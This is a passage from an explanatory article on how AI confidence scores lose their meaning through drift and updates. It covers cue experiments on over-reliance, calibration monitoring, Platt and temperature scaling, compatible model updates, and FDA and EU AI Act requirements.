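2. Compare the drone's actual reliability with the person's ability. The researchers assumed that the drone was better in good weather and people were better in the storm.
3. Flag the checkpoint if the person chose automatic inspection when manual inspection was better.
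4. Show a cue if the current checkpoint is flagged and so was at least one of the previous two.

A single lapse therefore produces no cue. Someone who chooses automatic inspection at checkpoints 10 and 12, but not at 11, gets a cue at 12. It appears just after the choice, so it can affect only later ones. Someone who chooses automatic inspection at every third checkpoint never gets a cue. (The paper is inconsistent about the earliest possible cue. The printed rule allows one at the eighth checkpoint, the results begin at the ninth, and the text excludes any before the tenth.)

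One group got no cues, and the other four each got a different kind: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a drone with cartoon eyes, or a speech balloon with the text "This choice might not be a good idea." The results cover the 116 people who inspected at least 15 checkpoints and exclude another 78 who strayed from the route and ran out of time.

| Cue | People | Manual inspection, good weather | Manual inspection, storm | Accuracy, storm |
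|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon eyes | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |

People without cues did not significantly change their choices, despite the thunder, the poor visibility and the reliability display. All four groups with cues inspected manually significantly more often in the storm than before it. But only the group with the written message did so significantly more often than the group without cues, and it was also significantly better at telling damaged roads from sound ones (sensitivity d′ of 0.92, compared with 0.38).

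The groups' accuracy in the storm did not differ significantly, but the differences were about as large as the change in choices would produce. Manual inspections were right 86% of the time in the storm and automatic ones 50%. For the group with the written message, this gives

expected accuracy = 0.63 × 86% + 0.37 × 50% = 73%

The observed figure was 72%. The same calculation gives 58% for the group without cues, compared with an observed 60%.

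Even with the written message, people used automatic inspection at more than a third of the checkpoints in the storm. They had some reason to, because it was faster. The researchers estimated that inspecting all 22 checkpoints manually would have taken 550 seconds, 40 more than the limit.

Okamura and Yamada suggest that the written message worked best because the word "choice" pointed to what people should reconsider. They also suspect that the noise of the drone and the storm masked the tone. The cues differed in several ways at once, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered.

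### When a system cannot detect its own decline

The rule works only if the system has a correct estimate of its own reliability. The researchers set that reliability in the experiment, but for the scan aid, the obvious estimate is the confidence score, which has become inaccurate.

If the rule used the aid's reported 80% as the aid's actual accuracy, it would rate the aid above the user, classify following an "80%" positive call as sensible and show no cue. Okamura and Yamada also define a mirror-image rule for under-reliance, which they did not test. If the user had already relearned and worked alone, that rule would classify this correct decision as a mistake, and its cue could lead the user back to the aid. To avoid these errors, the developer or the hospital has to measure the aid's accuracy from outcomes.

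The rule also needs an estimate of the user's accuracy without the AI, and an average can mislead here too. A novice who gets 55% of cases right alone does better by following AI advice that is right 60% of the time, so a cue based on the typical user's 70% accuracy would be a false alarm.

### Scores shown as frequencies

The most complete signal would show how often answers with a given score have been right. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested a related display in a skin cancer task. Fifty people without medical training judged 15 images, three of which showed cancer, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right on 12 images. Participants saw no confidence score, the raw score, a calibrated score, or the calibrated score as a frequency. The frequency version showed that, out of 100 similar images, the AI would call 72 benign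 and be right about 51 of them.

Cao and colleagues found that people in the frequency group were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when its confidence was higher. They found no relation between the two in the other three groups. The frequency format therefore changed which advice people followed, but it did not reduce over-reliance. When the AI was wrong and participants had disagreed with it, they switched to its answer in 12 of 21 cases with frequencies and 8 of 18 cases with no confidence information, which was not a reliable difference.

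The AI's errors may help explain this. Its raw confidence was 94% in one of its three wrong answers and 82% in another, so people who paid more attention to confidence had good reason to accept those two answers. The groups were also small, with about a dozen people each.

Cao and colleagues cite a study in which showing people any accuracy figure for an AI increased their reliance on it, even when the figure was 50% on a choice between two options. If people treat such a figure as a recommendation, that could help explain why the drone's reliability display had so little effect.

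The frequencies in the skin cancer task came from the calibrated score, not from a running count of outcomes. If the score lost its calibration, the frequencies would be wrong too. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) similarly notes that accuracy feedback from one dataset becomes unreliable when the AI then receives different data.

A running count would eventually correct itself. Suppose the scan aid's display covered the last 100 known outcomes of "80%" positive calls. After 50 new outcomes, half the count would date from before the change, and the display would show about 70%. After 100, it would show close to 60%, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. At one known outcome per 50 cases, a single user would need about 5,000 cases to supply 100 outcomes, so a useful display would have to combine outcomes from many users.

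### Ignored warnings

People often ignore warnings that give them nothing specific to act on. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) observed 15 people using a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks. At each of 144 steps, software estimated the person's trust, mainly from whether they accepted the answer, and compared it with an estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness. When trust was too high, the screen showed "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes."

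When this warning appeared alone, estimated trust stayed the same at 21 of 26 steps. At some steps, a hidden operator also changed the chatbot's instructions, for example to make it correct an error or explain its answer. Across all 21 steps that combined such a change with a message, estimated trust rose at 14, fell at five and stayed the same at two. People apparently responded to the content of the new answer and paid little attention to the standard message. But the study had no comparison group without messages, so it cannot establish the effect of either the messages or the changed instructions.

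Some of the messages were also mistimed. The software lowered its estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness as soon as the operator introduced a flaw, so it could classify people as too trusting before they had seen the flawed answer. In all 15 sessions, the software began by classifying the user as too distrustful, because its starting estimate was the chatbot's score of 92.5% on a general knowledge test, which had little to do with the task.

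In the drone experiment, many people kept making choices that triggered cues. At the fifteenth checkpoint, 63% of the group with the cartoon eyes and 56% of the group with the triangle got a cue, compared with 7% of the group with the written message.

One response is to adjust how often signals appear for each user. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, tested an image classifier that displayed a request for help when its confidence fell below a threshold. In the first round, the threshold started at 50%. It dropped by five points whenever the user ignored a request and rose by five whenever the user stepped in without one.

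This rule spares users unwanted requests, but people who rely on the AI too much, and so most need the requests, could see them less and less. After four ignored requests, the threshold would be 30%, so an answer with 40% confidence would no longer trigger a request.

In the same study, better-targeted requests seem to have improved decisions as well as trust ratings. Participants worked with two classifiers that were both right 80% of the time, but one had confidence scores that separated right answers from wrong ones much better. With that classifier, team performance was about 5% higher and stated trust about 40% higher, though only eight people took part in each of the two rounds.

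### False alarms

None of these experiments tested how people respond to different rates of false alarms. In the drone experiment, cues appeared only in the storm, when automatic inspection was worse than the average person. Real monitoring software would sometimes report a change when there was none.

Suppose software checks the scan aid once a week, using outcomes from many users. It detects 90% of real changes and raises a false alarm in 5% of the weeks when nothing has changed. If the aid changes once a year, the software will produce about 2.5 false alarms and 0.9 true ones a year, so about one alarm in four will be true.

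Following the "80%" positive calls improves a user's accuracy if nothing has changed and reduces it by the same amount if the calls have become less reliable. Abandoning the calls after an alarm therefore improves accuracy, on average, only if more than half of alarms are true. A user with no other evidence would be acting sensibly by ignoring every alarm, but would also miss the real change.

The software could instead notify users only after positive checks in two consecutive weeks. If errors in different weeks are unrelated, this would cut false alarms to about one every eight years, and about six in seven alarms would be correct. However, users would hear about a real change at least a week later. At 20 scans a day, the scan aid's user would follow about eight more misleading "80%" calls in that time.

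## How developers can keep a score's meaning steady

A single user of the scan aid may need months to learn that "80%" positive calls are now right only 60% of the time. A developer who collects outcomes from 100 users sees 100 times as many cases, and may be able to correct the scores before most users have changed how they read them. A later correction can leave users who have already adjusted with an outdated reading of the scores.

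### Comparing scores with outcomes

Developers can do a basic check by sorting answers into confidence bands and comparing each band's average score with its accuracy. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes an ongoing version that computes the expected calibration error (ECE) on cases whose outcomes are already known and compares it with the ECE under normal conditions.

Because the ECE does not reveal which scores went wrong or in which direction, the developer also needs the bands themselves, separately for each kind of answer and each group of patients. Overall accuracy can be even more misleading. Suppose the scan aid detects 75% of diseased people and wrongly flags 12.5% of healthy ones, which fits the figures used so far. When the share of patients with the disease fell from 40% to 20%, its overall accuracy rose:

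old accuracy = 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 87.5% = 82.5%

new accuracy = 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 87.5% = 85%

The aid is right more often on healthy people, who now make up more of its patients, but the share of its positive calls that are correct has fallen from 80% to 60%.

Checking accuracy separately for each combination of score band, kind of answer and patient group takes more data. An accuracy of 80% measured on 100 outcomes has a standard error of four percentage points. Four bands, two kinds of answer and five patient groups make 40 combinations, so collecting 100 outcomes for each would take at least 4,000 in total.

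Frequent checks also raise false alarms. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that someone who tests calibration every day at the usual 5% significance level will almost certainly get a false alarm within a year. Farran's alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. For the scan aid, a simple version starts with a stake of 1 and changes it as the ideal observer's odds changed earlier, doubling it after each wrong "80%" positive call and multiplying it by 0.75 after each right one. If the calls are still right 80% of the time, the average multiplier is

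0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1

The bettor then has no expected gain, so the chance of a false alarm at a stake of 20 is at most one in 20, however long the checks continue.

This simple version assumes a drop to 60%. Farran's program, PITMonitor, learns from the data how to bet and allows for a change at any date. It raises an alarm when the relation between predictions and outcomes changes, even for the better, but not when a model's miscalibration stays the same. That suits experienced users, whose mapping goes out of date only when that relation changes.

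In simulations with numerical predictions, PITMonitor detected changes at rates competitive with the best standard methods. It was much slower to detect changes that affected only some inputs. A long stable history can also delay detection, much as it does for a user who weighs all past outcomes equally.

### When outcomes arrive late or never

Banks may not learn that a card payment was fraudulent until days or weeks later, and some medical outcomes take years. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a monitor that raised an alarm when the share of positive predictions that were correct fell by more than 5%. When outcomes were available immediately, the alarm came soon after the decline began. When outcomes arrived a week late, the alarm came several simulation steps later, and when they arrived a month late, it never came. But the simulation covered only about 33 days, so a month's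 delay left the monitor with about three days of outcomes.

Developers can try to estimate accuracy without outcome data by using a model's average confidence, as some monitoring software does. The two are equal if the model is calibrated. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, explains that such estimates become biased, usually upwards, when calibration deteriorates. The scan aid's positive calls have an average confidence of 79%, so this method would miss the fall to 60% accuracy.

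Developers can also monitor a model's inputs for changes. Solozobov added artificial changes to a set of about 590,000 card transactions and tried to detect them without using fraud outcomes. The monitor caught every change that altered the inputs, but it missed changes in how inputs related to fraud when the inputs looked the same, which no method that uses only inputs could detect.

A base-rate shift does leave a trace, because the aid makes fewer positive calls when fewer patients are ill:

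share of positive calls = 75% × base rate + 12.5% × (1 − base rate)

The share was 37.5% when the base rate was 40%. It is now 25%, which implies a base rate of 20%. This method, known as adjusted counting, lets the developer estimate the new base rate without observing any outcomes.

The estimate holds only if the base rate alone has changed. Suppose instead that the base rate stayed at 40% but a new scanner made the aid miss more disease. The share of positive calls could again fall to 25%. Those calls would be right 70% of the time, but a developer who blamed the base rate would estimate 60%.

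If the developer would otherwise never learn the outcomes, it can pay experts to judge a random sample of cases. The sample should be random because the cases that doctors happen to follow up may not be typical. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) also lists methods that compare a model's predictions with those of a second model. Disagreements can point to possible errors, but they don't show which model is wrong, and both models could make the same mistake.

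### Correcting the scores

A developer who has outcomes can fit a correction:

corrected log-odds = a × reported log-odds + b

This is *Platt scaling*, and a and b are the values that best fit cases with known outcomes. It has the same form as Li and Steyvers's model of how a user reads scores. With recalibration, software therefore makes the adjustment that users would otherwise have to make in their heads.

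For the scan aid's base-rate shift, a is 1 and b is −0.98, the constant found earlier. These values lower the log-odds of a reported 80% chance of disease from 1.39 to 0.41. The aid now reports 60% on these calls, and 60% of them are right. The confidence of an "absent" answer reported at 80% rises to 91%.

The same correction lowers the chance of disease on positive calls from 60% to 36% and from 70% to 47%. Both are below 50%, so an aid that always gives the more likely answer should now answer "absent". That changes 300 of every 1,000 positive calls, and 170 of those 300 answers are then right, up from 130. Users will notice changed answers as well as changed scores.

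Temperature scaling is the special case in which b is zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls it the simplest and most effective method. Temperature scaling cannot lower accuracy, because the model's preferred answer stays the same, but it can only move all scores towards 50% or all away from it. If it lowered the scan aid's "present" scores from 80% to 60%, it would lower the "absent" scores in the same way, although those should rise to 91%. In tests on language models that revise code, *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that temperature scaling could increase the ECE by up to 0.18.

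More flexible corrections need more data. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured how many labelled items per question type several methods needed to reduce a model's calibration error by more than 35%.

| Method | What it adjusts | Items needed per type of question |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | 10 |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | 20 |
| Histogram | Replaces each band's score with its observed accuracy | 40 |
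| Isotonic regression | Fits a series of steps that never go down as scores rise | 80 |

With 320 items per type, temperature scaling left an average error of 0.078 and Platt scaling left 0.046. Small samples also gave unstable results. The fitted temperature varied depending on which items the researchers used, by 3% for one large group and by 29% for a group that apparently had only 25 items.

*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) notes that a correction can be expected to last only while new cases resemble those used to fit it. But frequent refitting can itself slightly change a score's meaning. If the developer refitted each band every month on 100 new outcomes, chance alone would make the accuracy behind a displayed 60% vary by about five points from month to month, even if the aid and its patients stayed the same. Refitting only after strong evidence of a change avoids most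 of this variation.

### When a repair leaves users behind

Correcting an AI's scores helps users who take them at face value, but it can harm those who have learned to allow for the old error. No experiment appears to have tested this by correcting scores after people had learned the faulty ones, so the following example is a deduction.

Suppose a model's answers marked 90% are right 75% of the time. A user who is right 80% of the time without the model has learned to override those answers, which raises accuracy by five percentage points. The developer then recalibrates the model, and answers marked 90% are now right 90% of the time. If the user still overrides them, the user is right on 80% of those cases, ten points less than the model.

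If the developer halves the log-odds of every score, an answer that used to show 90% now shows 75%, and the answers now marked 90% are ones that used to show about 99%. The answers are no better than before, and the user used to follow the ones now marked 90%.

| Accuracy of the answers | Score before | Score after | User's results before | User's results after, with the old habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
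| 75% | 90% | 75% | 80% (overrides) | 80% (overrides) |
| 90% | 98.8% | 90% | 90% (follows) | 80% (overrides) |
| 95% | 99.7% | 95% | 95% (follows) | 95% (follows) |

The user had correctly learned to follow only answers marked above 94%. The right cut-off is now 80%, so by keeping the old one, the user loses accuracy on answers marked between 80% and 94%.

Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can learn to correct an AI's scores, designers may be able to tolerate more miscalibration. For a stable group of experienced users, leaving a familiar error in place might do less harm than fixing it without telling them. But new users tend to take high scores roughly at face value and would be misled until they learned to correct them.

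The scan aid's developer has a similar timing problem. The aid's users first learned that "80%" meant 80%, so an early correction restores the meaning they know. In the earlier example, a quick learner stopped following the "80%" calls after about seven weeks. A correction after that would help slower learners but could mislead those who had already adapted.

Developers could help both groups by telling users how to convert old scores to new ones. For the repaired model, the developer could write: "Answers that used to show 99% now show 90%, and they are right as often as before." This is safer than saying only that the old scores were too high, since people told that an AI was overconfident took less of its advice. The developer could also replace the percentages with a new format, so that users couldn't apply their old reading of the scores. Neither approach seems to have been tested after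 a repair.

### Updates that keep the old model's correct answers

Bansal and colleagues proposed a measure of how well an update preserves what users have learned. Their *compatibility score* is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

compatibility = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model gets right

In the earlier example of an update from 80% to 85% accuracy, the new AI kept 70 of the old one's 80 correct answers, so its compatibility is 87.5%.

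Bansal and colleagues tested how compatible ordinary retraining is by training models on 200 examples and then new ones on 5,000. They used logistic regression and a small neural network, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

| Prediction | Logistic regression: AUROC | Logistic regression: compatibility | Neural network: AUROC | Neural network: compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 0.68 → 0.72 | 72% | 0.59 → 0.73 | 53% |
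| Credit risk | 0.72 → 0.77 | 66% | 0.70 → 0.80 | 63% |
| Death in hospital | 0.68 → 0.77 | 40% | 0.71 → 0.84 | 76% |

Discrimination improved every time, but one mortality model was wrong on 60% of the cases its predecessor got right. This suggests that its accuracy may also have fallen. If the old model was right on 70% of all cases, the new one was right on only 28% from that group. Even if it was also right on the 30% that the old model got wrong, its accuracy would be 58%. AUROC can rise even when accuracy at a given threshold falls.

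Ordinary training penalizes each error in the same way, whether or not the old model made it. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty for cases the old model got right:

new penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × ordinary penalty on cases the old model got right

With λ = 1, an error on such a case is penalized twice as heavily. The first gains in compatibility reduce accuracy only slightly, but further gains reduce it more. In Microsoft's article on the research, the team suggests plotting this tradeoff so that developers can choose a point on the curve. The researchers also tried rewarding the new model for imitating the old one's probabilities, but this worked less well because the old model was less accurate and less well calibrated.

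The extra penalty can itself distort confidence scores. Suppose the old model answered "present" for a certain kind of scan, and 60% of these patients have the disease. With λ = 1, those 60% count double, so training pushes the new model towards

120 ÷ (120 + 40) = 75%

In general, the penalty multiplies the odds of the old model's answer by 1 + λ. If only 40% of the patients had the disease, the new model would still answer "present", with a score of 57%, although "absent" would be right more often. Compatibility can therefore reduce accuracy, and a developer who uses the penalty should check calibration afterwards.

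An update can keep every correct answer and still change what a score means. Suppose 100 answers are marked 90% confident and 90 of them are right. An update changes no answers but raises the confidence of another 50 from 70% to 90%, and 35 of those are right. Compatibility is 100%, but answers marked 90% are now right only 125 times out of 150, or 83%.

### Compatible updates of language models

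An answer that goes from right to wrong in an update is now called a *negative flip*. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates within families of small open models, such as Llama 3 to 3.1. Average accuracy rose by four to 20 points, but on one set of programming tasks, each new model failed 10 to 17 of the tasks its predecessor had solved. The old models had solved between 43 and 125, so compatibility, the share of those tasks the new model also solved, was at most 92%.

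Answers can flip even when the old model was confident in them, so users who rely on its high scores are not fully protected. On one multiple-choice test, the old model's low confidence predicted which answers would later flip moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84, but on the programming tasks the AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.64, often close to chance. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that confident, correct predictions can also flip in image classifiers.

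On the multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence predicted flips well among questions the old model had got right (AUROC 0.82 to 0.85), but a deployed system can't tell which questions those are. Across all questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, presumably because the new model is also unsure of many questions that both models get wrong.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repairs some flips but loses some of the new model's improvements. In one of the three cases they highlight, it repaired 29.4% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, while the other two showed no clear net gain. This approach also mixes answers from two models, so the same score could mean different things depending on which model answered.

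Some developers could keep a model's existing answers and change only which questions it declines to answer. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a way to do this for models that handle both images and text. The model either gives its old answer or abstains, so no answer can turn from right to wrong, and its abstention threshold is set to limit how many correct answers it withholds. But if the model withholds mostly wrong answers, the answers it still gives with a score of 80% will be right more often than before, and users will have to learn that.

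A developer can also cause flips by changing the system around the model. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies systems that search for documents before answering and identifies which individual queries get worse results when a new search component replaces the old one.

### Pinned versions, staged releases and change notes

Users can avoid an update by *pinning* a model version, which means continuing to use it after the developer releases a newer one. Retraining cannot change a pinned model's scores, but the developer can still change what they mean by altering the instructions, score formula or thresholds. Pinning also doesn't prevent a score's meaning from changing when the model is used on a new population.

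Pinning also means giving up improvements. In the earlier comparison, users who stayed with the old version would get an AI that was right on 77% of questions instead of 81.7%. The developer also has to keep old versions running, and when it withdraws one, that version's users face the changes from several updates at once.

A developer can test a new model before anyone relies on it. Solozobov describes how large payment processors run a candidate model alongside the current one before switching to it. Both models score the same cases, so the developer can measure compatibility, compare accuracy in each score band and fit a correction before users see the new scores. The developer has to run two models and wait for outcomes, and observation periods of 120 days or more are common for fraud models.

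Releasing the update to a few users first limits the harm if the update goes wrong and shows how people respond, but outcomes then arrive more slowly. If 5% of users get the new version, a check that would take four days with everyone's outcomes takes 80 days.

Change notes take fewer resources to provide but may be hard to write. Bansal and colleagues point out that an update can change a model's behaviour in many places at once, and that developers often can't summarize the changes in a way people can understand. Frequent updates would also require experts to keep retraining. A note about confidence scores can be much shorter, because it doesn't have to explain which answers changed. For the two versions compared earlier, it would only need to list how often answers at each of the three scores were right before and after the update.

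Even such a note would be accurate only for users whose cases resemble the developer's test cases. A hospital with a different base rate would need its own figures.

### What current rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices seek approval for planned changes in advance. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application each time. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what such a plan should contain.

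The FDA recommends that labelling warn users that updates may change a device's performance, summarize its current performance and explain how users will learn of changes. Manufacturers should also describe how they will tell users about any differences in performance. One stated purpose is that changed results "will be correctly interpreted by users". The FDA's list of questions for manufacturers covers many of the measures described above:

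- whether users will get release notes and see the version alongside the device's results
- whether they can opt out of an update
- whether the manufacturer can return devices to an earlier version
- how the manufacturer will detect changes in performance among particular groups of patients.

The guidance is not binding, and neither is the version issued in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. But a manufacturer that departs from an authorized plan will generally be breaking the law, and the FDA can require the plan to include labelling and notices. A promise in the plan to report calibration after each update could therefore become enforceable. Without such a promise, a manufacturer could follow the guidance's recommendations on performance by reporting other measures, such as the share of disease cases the device detects.

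The European Union's AI Act covers accuracy more directly. Its *Article 15* requires the instructions for a high-risk AI system to state the system's accuracy and the measures used. The system must also perform consistently throughout its life. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, these duties will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices.

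Article 15 does not specify which measures of accuracy are relevant. The European Commission's *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers more broadly to "performance metrics", which could include calibration. But neither the EU provisions nor the FDA's recommendations expressly require developers to tell users that calibration has changed. If the scan aid's instructions stated only its overall accuracy of 82.5%, no one could detect the problem from that figure, because the aid is now right 85% of the time.
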